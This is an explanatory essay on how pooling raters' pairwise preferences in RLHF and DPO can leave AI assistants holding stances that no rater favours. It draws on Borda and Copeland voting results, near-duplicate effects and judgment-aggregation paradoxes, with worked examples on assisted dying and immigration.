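# Whether Training on Pooled Human Preferences Gives AI Assistants Views That No One Holds

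## How do raters' judgments shape what an assistant says on contested questions?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. A model that has only this training makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, before any further training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore train the model further, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people, called raters, pairs of answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more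 answers like the ones the raters picked.

Much of what raters judge is style, such as clarity, tone and length. But people also ask assistants about abortion, immigration and eating animals, and many of these questions are contested, meaning that informed people disagree because their values differ, not only because some are mistaken. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such questions as having "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Developers can check sums and code automatically but not answers to contested questions, so they have to rely on somebody's judgment, and raters disagree with one another just as everyone else does. Pooling their choices into one training signal can leave the assistant with a position that none of them favours, or with a combination of positions that no one person holds.

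### One prompt, from raters to assistant

An answer's stance is the position it takes on a contested question. Suppose a model drafts two answers to the question "Should terminally ill adults be able to get a doctor's help to die?" The stance of answer A is yes, with safeguards. The stance of answer B is no, because frail and dependent people might feel pressured. A hundred raters compare the two answers, and sixty choose A.

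*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that real datasets contain only sparse comparisons from a small set of people, and that training has to generalize from these to prompts that nobody rated. An assistant's stance on assisted dying may therefore depend a good deal on what raters preferred on other topics.

Raters often mark their choice on a graded scale. Some early work at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used an eight-point scale, which did not allow ties. Lambert reports that the developers reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual layout for the resulting data as a row containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The row doesn't record how strongly the rater felt or who the rater was. In this example, sixty rows list A as the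 preferred answer and forty list B.

The developer then fits a reward model to the rows. This is a second language model, altered so that its output is a single number for each answer, and the numbers have to account for the raters' choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

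$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A scores 1 point higher and 88 percent if A scores 2 points higher. The developer fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters chose A 60 percent of the time, the best fit gives A a chance of exactly 60 percent, which corresponds to a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

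Finally the developer trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores, while holding it near the model it started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant's probability of giving each possible answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's. The first term is the average score of the assistant's answers. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. This is Lambert's notation. Halpern and colleagues use the reciprocal of his $\beta$, so their large values correspond to his small ones.

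In theory, the objective has an exact solution. The trained assistant's probability of giving each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If raters favor A over B sixty–forty, the starting model was equally likely to give either, and $\beta$ is 1, the assistant gives A 60 percent of the time, matching its raters. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or roughly 58 to 1. The assistant then gives A about 98 percent of the time, so the raters' sixty–forty split becomes something very like a settled opinion. The result also depends on the starting model. With $\beta$ at 1, a model that gave B 90 percent of the time before training would still give B about 86 percent of the time afterwards, even though most raters prefer A.

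### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does the same job with one model fewer. If the best assistant's probabilities follow from the scores, then the scores also follow from the probabilities. Solving the equation backwards gives the gap between the two answers:

$$r_A-r_B=\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

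The right-hand side contains only the probabilities of the assistant and the starting model, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap. The developer can therefore put this expression into the formula and adjust the assistant directly until it fits the raters' choices. For the two answers on assisted dying, that means raising the odds of A against B, relative to the starting model, until $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor of increase reaches 0.41. The idealized result is the same as the one worked out above.

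DPO is simpler and cheaper to run, which explains much of its popularity, but it doesn't change whose choices count or how they are combined. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns an implicit reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that DPO inherits the aggregation problem because it provides no "theory of whose preferences count".

### One shared preference, or many

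The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a single score shared by all raters, so it has to treat the forty people who chose B as judging the same underlying quality as the other sixty, but choosing differently because of noise. Halpern and colleagues describe raters under this approach as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) divides this view into three assumptions: each person has a preference about the answers, the rating task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree.

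The way raters' judgments shape an assistant's answers is partly inherited from older optimization methods. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace these methods to control theory, where engineers work with a clear definition of success and can encode it in a reward.

The assumption does no harm in many comparisons, and may well help. If a hundred people judge which of two summaries leaves out an article's main point, and twelve answer wrongly because they are in a hurry, pooling lets the correct answers outweigh the twelve mistakes. Assisted dying is different, as an example with two imaginary groups of raters shows.

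Raters who are nearly indifferent between A and B can produce essentially the same assistant as raters who are bitterly split. In one example group, every rater has a personal score gap of 0.41 in favour of A and would choose A 60% of the time. In a second group of a hundred, sixty raters have a gap of 5 in favour of A and forty have a gap of 5 in favour of B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the standard calculation, which averages the raters' individual probabilities of choosing A into one pooled win probability. The average is about 0.60 for both groups, so the developer gets essentially the same rows, reward model and assistant from either. For the split group, the fitted score is a mild lean towards A that describes none of the hundred raters and is smaller than their average personal gap of 1.

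Collecting more pairwise comparisons would not tell the groups apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that when raters differ, no finite set of pairwise choices can identify their mix of preferences, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. *PEBS* (2026) describes a related problem with rating scales, where pooling produces a reward model that fits an average rater who matches no individual rater. Those raters differ in how they use a scale from 0 to 100 rather than in their morals, but the arithmetic is similar.

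One common fix gives each rater a reliability number for how closely they track the shared score. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that this represents all differences between raters with a single parameter. The method works for careless raters. But applied to assisted dying, it could only treat the forty opponents as poor judges of something the sixty supporters judge well, and the opponents presumably wouldn't describe the disagreement that way.

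When raters' values differ, fitting a reward model settles a dispute as well as making an estimate. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, it settles the dispute by an eighteenth-century voting rule. How much of the disagreement in real datasets comes from values is a separate, empirical question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists time pressure, ambiguity and cultural context among the influences on a rater's judgment, and any of them could produce a forty percent minority.

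### Written principles and AI feedback

Human raters no longer supply the whole training signal. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a set of principles and a language model does much of the judging. As Lambert describes it, the model criticizes and revises its own answers in light of the principles. A model also compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle. Those picks replace raters' choices, and the rest of the training is unchanged.

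Companies now mix human and AI feedback. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the technical report that Anthropic issued with the model in February 2026) lists reinforcement learning from both. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still describes crowd workers doing "preference selection", but says this stage of training aims for behaviour in line with Claude's constitution, a long document about the values the company wants the model to have. When Anthropic published the current version in January 2026, it explained that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour that the company trains towards and tests against. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026,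 reorganizes the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent.

Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, so nobody outside the companies can trace an assistant's stance on assisted dying to raters, to a written principle or to a model's reading of one. Human ratings also reflect more than personal opinion, because raters work from detailed instructions. Lambert leaves open whether professional raters follow those instructions or their own values when the two conflict.

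A written document still pools many people's views. According to OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, and many more have weighed in. These contributors can argue and give reasons, whereas raters' choices are combined in a dataset without discussion. OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible once people write the tradeoffs down precisely.

### What "held by no one" can mean

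An assistant answers many contested questions, so its stances can be studied together as well as individually. A profile is the set of stances that a person, group or model takes across several questions. A constituency is a group of real people who share a stance or have nearly the same profile. These terms help separate three complaints that sound alike.

- A stance is held by no one in the first-choice sense when it is nobody's preferred answer to the question. One flatmate wants the heating at 18 degrees and the other at 24, so they set it to 21.
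- A profile is held by no one in the whole-profile sense when each stance in it has supporters but nobody holds all of them together. A family votes separately on starter, main course and dessert, and gets a dinner that none of them would have ordered.
- A stance or a profile is held by no one in the acceptance sense when no group would accept it even as a compromise. One friend wants the sea and the other the mountains, they book a motel halfway between, and both would rather have stayed at home.

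A position can be nobody's first choice and still be acceptable to most people. Both flatmates may be content at 21 degrees, and most people on each side of the assisted dying debate could live with a narrow law with strict conditions, even if it were nobody's ideal. The family dinner may consist entirely of dishes that somebody ranked first. The motel is the worst case, because no group would accept it and so it can hardly be any group's favourite.

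The claim that no one holds an assistant's views can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. To show that a stance is nobody's first choice, a researcher needs people's preferences on a single question. To show that nobody holds a whole profile of views, the researcher needs the same people's answers to several questions, which can't be recovered from data that doesn't identify raters, however large the dataset. Whether anyone finds a stance acceptable is even harder to determine from training data, because a rater who picks A over B may find both intolerable.

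## Which answer wins when raters disagree about one question?

The eighteenth-century voting rule that reward training follows under ideal conditions is the Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda published in the 1780s. In the usual version, every voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for each rival that a voter places below it. The candidate with the most points wins. Raters don't fill in ballots, but their pairwise choices contain the same information. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

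$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\sum_{z}D(z)\,P(y\succ z)$$

Here $P(y\succ z)$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$, and $D(z)$ is how often $z$ appears among the answers raters see. A comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win.

### The theorem and its proof

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training scores one answer above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give a shorter proof, roughly as follows.

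Fitting the model means adjusting every answer's score until no small change would improve the match with the raters' choices. If the model predicts fewer wins for an answer than it really has, raising the answer's score improves the match. If the model predicts too many, lowering the score does. At the best fit, then, each answer's real win rate equals its predicted one:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\sum_{z}D(z)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}}$$

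Replacing $r_y$ on the right-hand side with a variable $t$ gives a function that is the same for every answer and rises whenever $t$ rises. So an answer with a higher win rate always has a higher score, which completes the proof.

The scores come out in Borda order even if raters depart from the Bradley–Terry model by disagreeing about values, making careless mistakes or both. The argument does assume unlimited data, so that the developer knows the share of raters on each side of every comparison. It also assumes that training can change one answer's score without changing any other, and that a best fit exists. If every rater prefers one answer to all the rest, its score rises without limit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single solution and leaves the order unchanged.

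The mathematics is much older than AI assistants. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, Daniels and Jech restated it later, and Anderson and colleagues published the theorem in close to its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who also credit related results by Rajkumar and Agarwal, contributed by applying the theorem to what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity.

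*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that with enough data, DPO also follows Borda order. The order applies to the trained assistant's probability of giving each answer divided by the starting model's.

### A winner that nobody ranks first

Suppose the prompt is "Who should get priority for immigration visas?" and the model drafts four answers. Answer a puts skilled workers first, b puts refugees first, c puts relatives of citizens first, and m divides the visas evenly among them. The raters fall into three groups of equal size, with these rankings:

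- Skilled-worker group: a > m > b > c
- Refugee group: b > m > c > a
- Family group: c > m > a > b

The table gives the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column. If the four answers are equally common, an answer's Borda score is the average of its row.

| | a | b | c | m | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (skilled workers) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.458 |
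| b (refugees) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.458 |
| c (relatives) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.458 |
| m (even split) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.625 |

The even split wins easily, although no rater ranks it first. Each group prefers its own answer but ranks the even split above the answers that the other two groups want. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda generally rewards broad acceptability over depth of support. Critics have long complained that it favours bland candidates over distinctive ones, though blandness may or may not be a fault in an answer about visas.

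The fitted scores for a, b and c are equal, and the score for m is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the starting model was equally likely to give any of the four answers and $\beta$ is 1, the trained assistant gives m 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of m against any one of the others rise from 2:1 to 1,024:1, and the assistant gives m 99.7% of the time. It almost never gives a, b or c, though each was the first choice of a third of the raters.

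The answer that gets the largest boost can still be uncommon, because the result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave m 10% of the time and each of its three rivals 30%, m would still be the least common of the four at a $\beta$ of 1.

The equal scores for a, b and c also hide what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Two thirds of the raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent. A single score per answer can't represent this cycle, so the fitted model wrongly predicts an even split on all three comparisons.

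### Strong preferences and weak ones

The visa example uses only the order of each rater's preferences. Shirali and colleagues constructed a case in which the strength of those preferences matters too. Three equally common types of rater judge short, medium and long summaries, and the numbers are the rewards each type assigns to them.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
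| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average reward is about 1.33 for short and for long summaries and 1 for medium ones, yet training ranks medium first. When medium is compared with long, Type A raters favour long by 3 points, and under the Bradley–Terry formula they choose it 95% of the time. Types B and C favour medium by 1 point and choose it 73% of the time. A 3-point preference moves the choice only about twice as far from fifty–fifty as a 1-point preference does, so two mild preferences for medium outweigh one strong preference for long. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the general point that Borda tends to underweight extreme likes and dislikes compared with an average of rewards.

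This is a fairly weak example of a view that no one holds, because type C raters slightly prefer medium summaries to the other lengths and because medium wins by a tiny margin. Its Borda score is 0.502, against 0.499 for each of the other two lengths, and the gap in fitted scores is about 0.013. Even with $\beta$ at 0.1, an assistant that started with no favourite length would write medium summaries 36% of the time and each of the other lengths 32%.

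Shirali and colleagues then looked for the effect in real opinions. They used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next vehicle purchase, from A ("very likely") to D ("not at all likely"). The researchers sorted respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and those who leaned neither way or refused to say (7%). They then used a standard model of choice to estimate, from each group's answers, the reward that the group attaches to each option. When all four options were equally common as alternatives, C had the highest Borda score, although every group ranked it only second or third. D would have won if the groups' rewards had been averaged. Republicans ranked D first, and the unaffiliated group ranked it second.

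That result treats each political group as one person, but some respondents presumably chose C as their own preference, not as a compromise. Nobody in the survey compared two AI answers, so the pairwise preferences come from the choice model. Shirali and colleagues picked this question as an illustration. They report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys, but a handful of selected questions can't show how often such discrepancies occur. The example does show that with ordinary survey opinions, not just invented numbers, an option can come out on top that no large group would have ranked first.

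### The alternatives help decide the winner

In the electric-car example, C lost first place when Shirali and colleagues made some options moderately more common as alternatives and others less so, even though no respondent's opinion had changed. The ranking changed because an answer's win rate depends on which opponents it meets. This dependence enters the Borda score through the term $D(z)$.

They give an example with three answers, P, Q and R. Half the raters give them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Q beats P in 50.2% of choices, but P beats R in 57% and Q beats R in only 52%. If R makes up 2% of the alternatives and P and Q share the rest equally, Q has the higher Borda score. If R's share rises to 4%, P overtakes Q. R comes last in both cases, but its frequency determines which of the other two comes first. More data wouldn't change this, because the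 example already assumes an infinite amount.

Near-duplicates have the same effect, and it can be larger. In the earlier example, a hundred raters split sixty–forty on assisted dying. Answer A supports it with safeguards, and answer B opposes it. With only these two answers, A wins. If the model also drafts B′, which makes the same case as B in clumsier prose, the sixty supporters still prefer A to both, and the forty opponents still prefer both to A. But all hundred raters prefer B to B′, which raises B's score. If the three answers are equally common, A's Borda score is 0.57 and B's is 0.63, so the minority's answer wins.

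Adding a paraphrase of an answer can change the winner even if raters like it exactly as much as the original. Without m, the other three answers in the visa example tie at 0.5. If we then add such a paraphrase of the refugee answer, the skilled-worker answer wins with 0.54 because it beats both versions of the refugee answer, and the relatives answer drops to 0.46. This can't happen when m, the even split, is included. Some compromises win only because of the alternatives they are compared with, but m would win whatever the mix of the four answers, because it does at least as well as any rival against every possible opponent.

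Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward training is sensitive to near-duplicate answers. Such duplicates are likely because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the candidates usually come from a language model whose output clusters around a few ways of responding, so a single substantive answer may appear in many paraphrases. How often a stance appears among the candidates then depends partly on what the model already tended to write, regardless of what raters think of it.

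Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Ten paraphrases of one answer would then together get roughly the weight of a single answer. They tested this on answers to one prompt, using language models in place of human raters. When they added near-copies of answers to the data, the output of standard training changed significantly more than that of the weighted method. The test was small, and the method relies on a measure of distance between texts. For assisted dying, somebody would have to decide whether "yes" and "yes, with safeguards" are two wordings of one stance or two different stances, and people who disagree about assisted dying may well disagree about that too.

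### Taking the majority's choice first

Developers sometimes collect several judgments on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments do this. The practice leads to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, so a 51-to-49 win counts as much as a 99-to-1 win. When only one rater judges each pair, that rater's choice goes into training as it is.

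The two rules can pick different winners. In the assisted dying example with the clumsy paraphrase, A beats both B and B′ by sixty to forty, while B beats only B′, so Copeland's rule puts A back in first place. In the example with P, Q and R, answer Q beats each of the others by a small majority, so it wins no matter how common R is.

Copeland's rule is also harder to manipulate in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under Borda. A third answer on assisted dying, N, might allow it only in the last weeks of life. If fifty-five raters prefer N to A, forty-five prefer A to N, and everyone ranks B last, N wins under Borda with 0.68 to A's 0.65. But if the forty-five pretend to prefer B to N, N falls to 0.53 and A wins. The same pretence doesn't change the result under Copeland's rule, because N still beats each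 rival by fifty-five to forty-five.

But majority voting doesn't prevent the outcome in the visa example. The even split beats each of its three rivals by two to one, so it also wins under Copeland's rule. Some near-duplicates can still change the result too. Without m, adding the paraphrased refugee answer gives the skilled-worker answer two majority wins and its rivals one each, so the skilled-worker answer wins again.

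### When all the raters agree and the scores don't

Every result so far assumed that each answer's score could be set independently. On that assumption, if every rater prefers answer Y to answer X, Y gets the higher score. This follows from the Borda theorem. Anyone who prefers X to some third answer must also prefer Y to it, so Y wins at least as often as X against every other answer, and Y wins every comparison with X. The winner may be nobody's favourite, but there is never another answer that all the raters prefer to it.

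Real reward models can't keep a separate score for every possible answer. They compute scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every answer, which lets them score answers that nobody has rated. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest such model, in which each answer is a list of numbers, its score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and training chooses the weights. They proved that the best-fitting weights can rank X above Y even when every rater prefers Y. Their proof uses six answers, two features and two blocs of raters with nearly opposite rankings. One value in the proof is wrong, but Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, say it can be corrected without affecting the result.

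An invented case with rounder numbers makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose a reward model scores answers on assisted dying by two features, how permissive they are and how much detail they give. Sixty raters value a unit of permissiveness and a unit of detail equally. Thirty raters dislike permissiveness, and they dislike detail too, but only a tenth as much. All ninety judge the following pairs:

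- ten pairs in which one answer is more permissive by 1 unit, with no other difference
- ten pairs in which one answer is more detailed by 10 units, with no other difference
- one pair, X and Y, in which Y is less permissive by 1 unit and more detailed by 3

All ninety raters prefer Y, which is more detailed and less permissive than X. The sixty value the added detail more than the lost permissiveness. The thirty like that Y is less permissive and hardly mind the extra detail. On each of the other twenty pairs, the raters split sixty to thirty in favour of the more permissive or more detailed answer.

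A sixty–thirty split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.69, whether the two answers differ by 1 unit or by 10. If the twenty disputed pairs were the only data, training would assign a weight of 0.69 to a unit of permissiveness and 0.069 to a unit of detail. These weights would badly misrepresent the raters' tastes, because the sixty care equally about the two. The unanimous choice of Y moves the weights in the right direction, to 0.45 and 0.077, but not far enough. Y gains 0.23 for its detail but loses 0.45 for being less permissive, so it scores 0.22 below X. If X and Y were the only answers available for their prompt, training would push the assistant towards the one that all ninety raters rejected.

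Different weights would rank Y first, but they would fit the disputed pairs less well, and those outnumber the other pair twenty to one. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. When raters disagree, large weights increase the training loss because they produce confident predictions that many raters contradict. The total weight is therefore limited, and the comparisons that are most frequent, or that involve the largest differences between answers, have the most influence on how it is distributed. A unanimous preference can be overridden just because it concerns an unusual kind of difference.

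Taking majority votes first doesn't stop the combined ranking from reversing a preference that every rater shares. Ge and colleagues proved that when scores are weighted sums of features, every rule that uses only majority preferences sometimes does this. They designed a rule that avoids the problem by building a ranking from the top down by Copeland score, choosing only among rankings that some set of weights can produce and that keep every unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues note that this guarantee depends on the features being able to express each rater's own ranking, which a developer couldn't check without collecting complete rankings.

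### From weighted sums to real reward models

A reward model more flexible than a weighted sum can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for scores given by a polynomial of any fixed degree, and for scores from a neural network with one hidden layer and limits on the size of its parameters. Three raters are enough in both cases. Each counterexample is tailored to a model of a particular size, though, and larger models need counterexamples with more answers. For a polynomial of degree 2 the construction uses 8 answers, and for degree 10 it uses 112.

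Hollender and Kraiczy showed that weighted-sum scores respect unanimity if the comparisons in the data cover every kind of difference between answers evenly and all the differences are the same size. In the invented case above, shrinking the 10-unit differences in detail to 1 unit would be enough to put Y back above X. No actual dataset covers every possible difference evenly. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that unanimity can fail under even coverage if the sizes vary.

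Large groups of raters rarely agree perfectly on contested questions, so they would seldom have a unanimous preference to reverse. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating principles as the voters instead, such as the helpfulness and harmlessness that some developers ask raters or AI judges to apply. There may be only a few principles, and they will often favor the same answer. Reversing a unanimous preference would then mean rewarding an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than the alternative.

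Neither paper proves that the reward models behind deployed assistants do this. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network that language models use. Their proofs also hold the features fixed. Developers often train the features along with the final weights, so a real reward model might learn a feature that separates X from Y. All the theorems are about what can happen when answers are placed deliberately to produce the result. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical.

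Nasipuri and colleagues came closest to measuring how often pooled scores contradict what most raters prefer. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group deliberation, and sampled 500 sets of rankings, in each of which five people had ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They turned each statement into 768 numerical features with an off-the-shelf language model, then scored it by a weighted sum of those features, fitted with the standard Bradley–Terry method. The scores reversed about 2.2% of the preferences that all five people shared and about 23% of those held by a non-unanimous majority. A method designed to avoid such reversals, using the same features, reversed 0.4% and 1.7%, so the features could have accommodated most of the unanimous preferences that the standard method got wrong. The data are real people's rankings of statements on questions of public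 debate, but five people agree much more easily than a hundred, and a weighted sum of fixed features is very different from the reward model of a commercial assistant.

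## Can majority answers add up to a set of views nobody holds?

The even split in the visa example won although no rater ranked it first. An assistant can also have the opposite problem, where a majority of raters agrees with it on each question but no rater agrees with it on all of them. Social choice theorists know this problem from elections.

Suppose three voters elect a president, a senator and a representative, choosing between a Democrat (D) and a Republican (R) for each office. The first voter picks DDR, meaning Democrats for president and senator and a Republican for representative. The second picks DRD and the third RDD. Democrats win every office by two votes to one, so the outcome is DDD, which none of the voters chose. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) named this effect in *The paradox of multiple elections*.

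In that example, four other combinations also get no votes. Brams and colleagues built a larger one, with 13 voters, in which the winner is the only combination that nobody chose:

| Combination | DDD | DDR | DRD | DRR | RDD | RDR | RRD | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Of 13 voters, seven want a Republican president, seven want a Democratic senator and seven want a Democratic representative. Each of these candidates wins by seven to six, so the combined result is RDD. Any two of these majorities share three voters, but no voter wants all three winners.

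With only two offices, at least one person must have voted for the winning pair, because any two majorities of the same voters overlap. The overlap can be small, though. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, but only 18% of members voted for both. Another 36% backed only the trade agreement and 32% backed only the budget.

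By one measure, the winning combination fits the voters' choices best. If a combination gains a point for each office on which a voter agrees with it and loses a point for each disagreement, Brams and colleagues proved that the office-by-office winner always has the highest total. In the three-voter example, DDD gets 3 points, while each voter's own choice gets only 1. They also stress that a winner with no votes is nobody's first choice, but that this doesn't mean most voters would prefer some other combination.

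But the points give every office equal weight and assume that a voter's opinion about one office doesn't depend on who wins the others. If people do care about the combination, the outcome can be much worse. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) cites work by Lacy and Niou in which the winning combination would lose a head-to-head vote against every other one, which is close to the example of the motel between the sea and the mountains.

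### The 1990 ballot in Los Angeles County

In November 1990, California voters faced 28 statewide propositions, on subjects from child care to term limits. Brams and colleagues analysed about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where 11 of the propositions won a majority. No voter had chosen the winning side on all 28.

They point out that this is not very surprising. Twenty-eight yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, so more than 99% of them would get no votes even if every voter filled in a different ballot. Abstentions made a match even less likely, because between 7% and 16% of voters skipped each proposition, and anyone who skipped even one couldn't match the winning combination. The most common ballots came from voters who abstained on everything (1.75%) or voted no on everything (1.72%).

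An assistant answers far more than 28 contested questions, so it is very unlikely that anyone agrees with it on all of them. Most people would also be very unlikely to find someone who agrees with them on that many questions. A complete match is therefore a poor test of whether an assistant's set of views is unusual, and a later section covers better tests.

Three of the propositions, all bond issues to pay for environmental measures, make a stronger case because three questions allow only eight combinations of answers. The majority results were yes, no, yes (YNY), a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen and that ranked fifth of the eight. About half the voters were consistently for or against the bonds, with 26% voting yes on all three and 25% voting no on all three, but the county's overall result matched neither group.

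Six percent of 1.8 million is about 100,000 people, so YNY was rare, but people did vote that way. Brams and colleagues call it a hodgepodge because it is pro-environment on two bonds and anti-environment on the other. That seems a little harsh, since a voter who thought two of the projects were worth the money and the other was a waste would have had good reason to vote YNY.

### Unpopular and contradictory combinations

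Majority voting can also produce combinations that, unlike YNY, can't be right whatever anyone thinks of them. In an example from Grandi, three voters decide on three projects, and each approves a different pair. Every project gets two of the three votes, so all three pass. If there is money for all three, the result is merely a combination that nobody voted for. If there is money for only two, the same votes produce a result that exceeds the budget, although every voter stayed within it.

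Grandi notes that one can always find a rule that every voter obeys and the winning combination breaks, such as "the outcome must match somebody's ballot." So a combination is contradictory in an interesting sense only if the rule it breaks has a basis other than the ballots, such as a budget or the laws of logic.

In the best-known case, described by List and Pettit (2002) in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

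| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority answers contradict the law that all three accept. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because the court has to override a majority somewhere. If it votes on the first two questions and derives the third from them, it finds the defendant liable even though two judges disagree. If it votes only on liability, the defendant goes free, but the court can't justify the verdict with the majority's answers to the first two questions. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to the problem in 1986, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces problems of the same structure back to Poisson in 1837.

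In List and Pettit's second, more extreme example, three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these points, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But two of the three accept any given point, so a decision based on the majority's view of each point would approve the sacrifice that all three oppose.

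An assistant could end up in the same position as the court. Suppose all its raters agree that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong if and only if animal suffering matters a great deal and factory farming causes a lot of it. If they split as the judges did, the assistant could tell one user that animal suffering matters a great deal, another that factory farming causes a lot of it, and a third that buying the meat is not wrong.

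Grandi showed that majority voting with an odd number of voters never breaks a rule that every voter obeys, as long as each condition in the rule links at most two answers, such as "nobody may accept both of these". If majorities accepted both, at least one voter would be in both majorities and would have broken the rule. When a condition links three answers, the majorities may have no voter in common, so the majority result can break the condition even though every voter obeys it.

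### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only method with this problem. List and Pettit consider a group of at least two people judging a set of propositions that includes two basic ones, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (for every proposition, the person accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts any proposition in the set that follows from those judgments). The method for pooling them has to meet three conditions:

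- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it gives the same result if people swap their judgments with one another.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on people's judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

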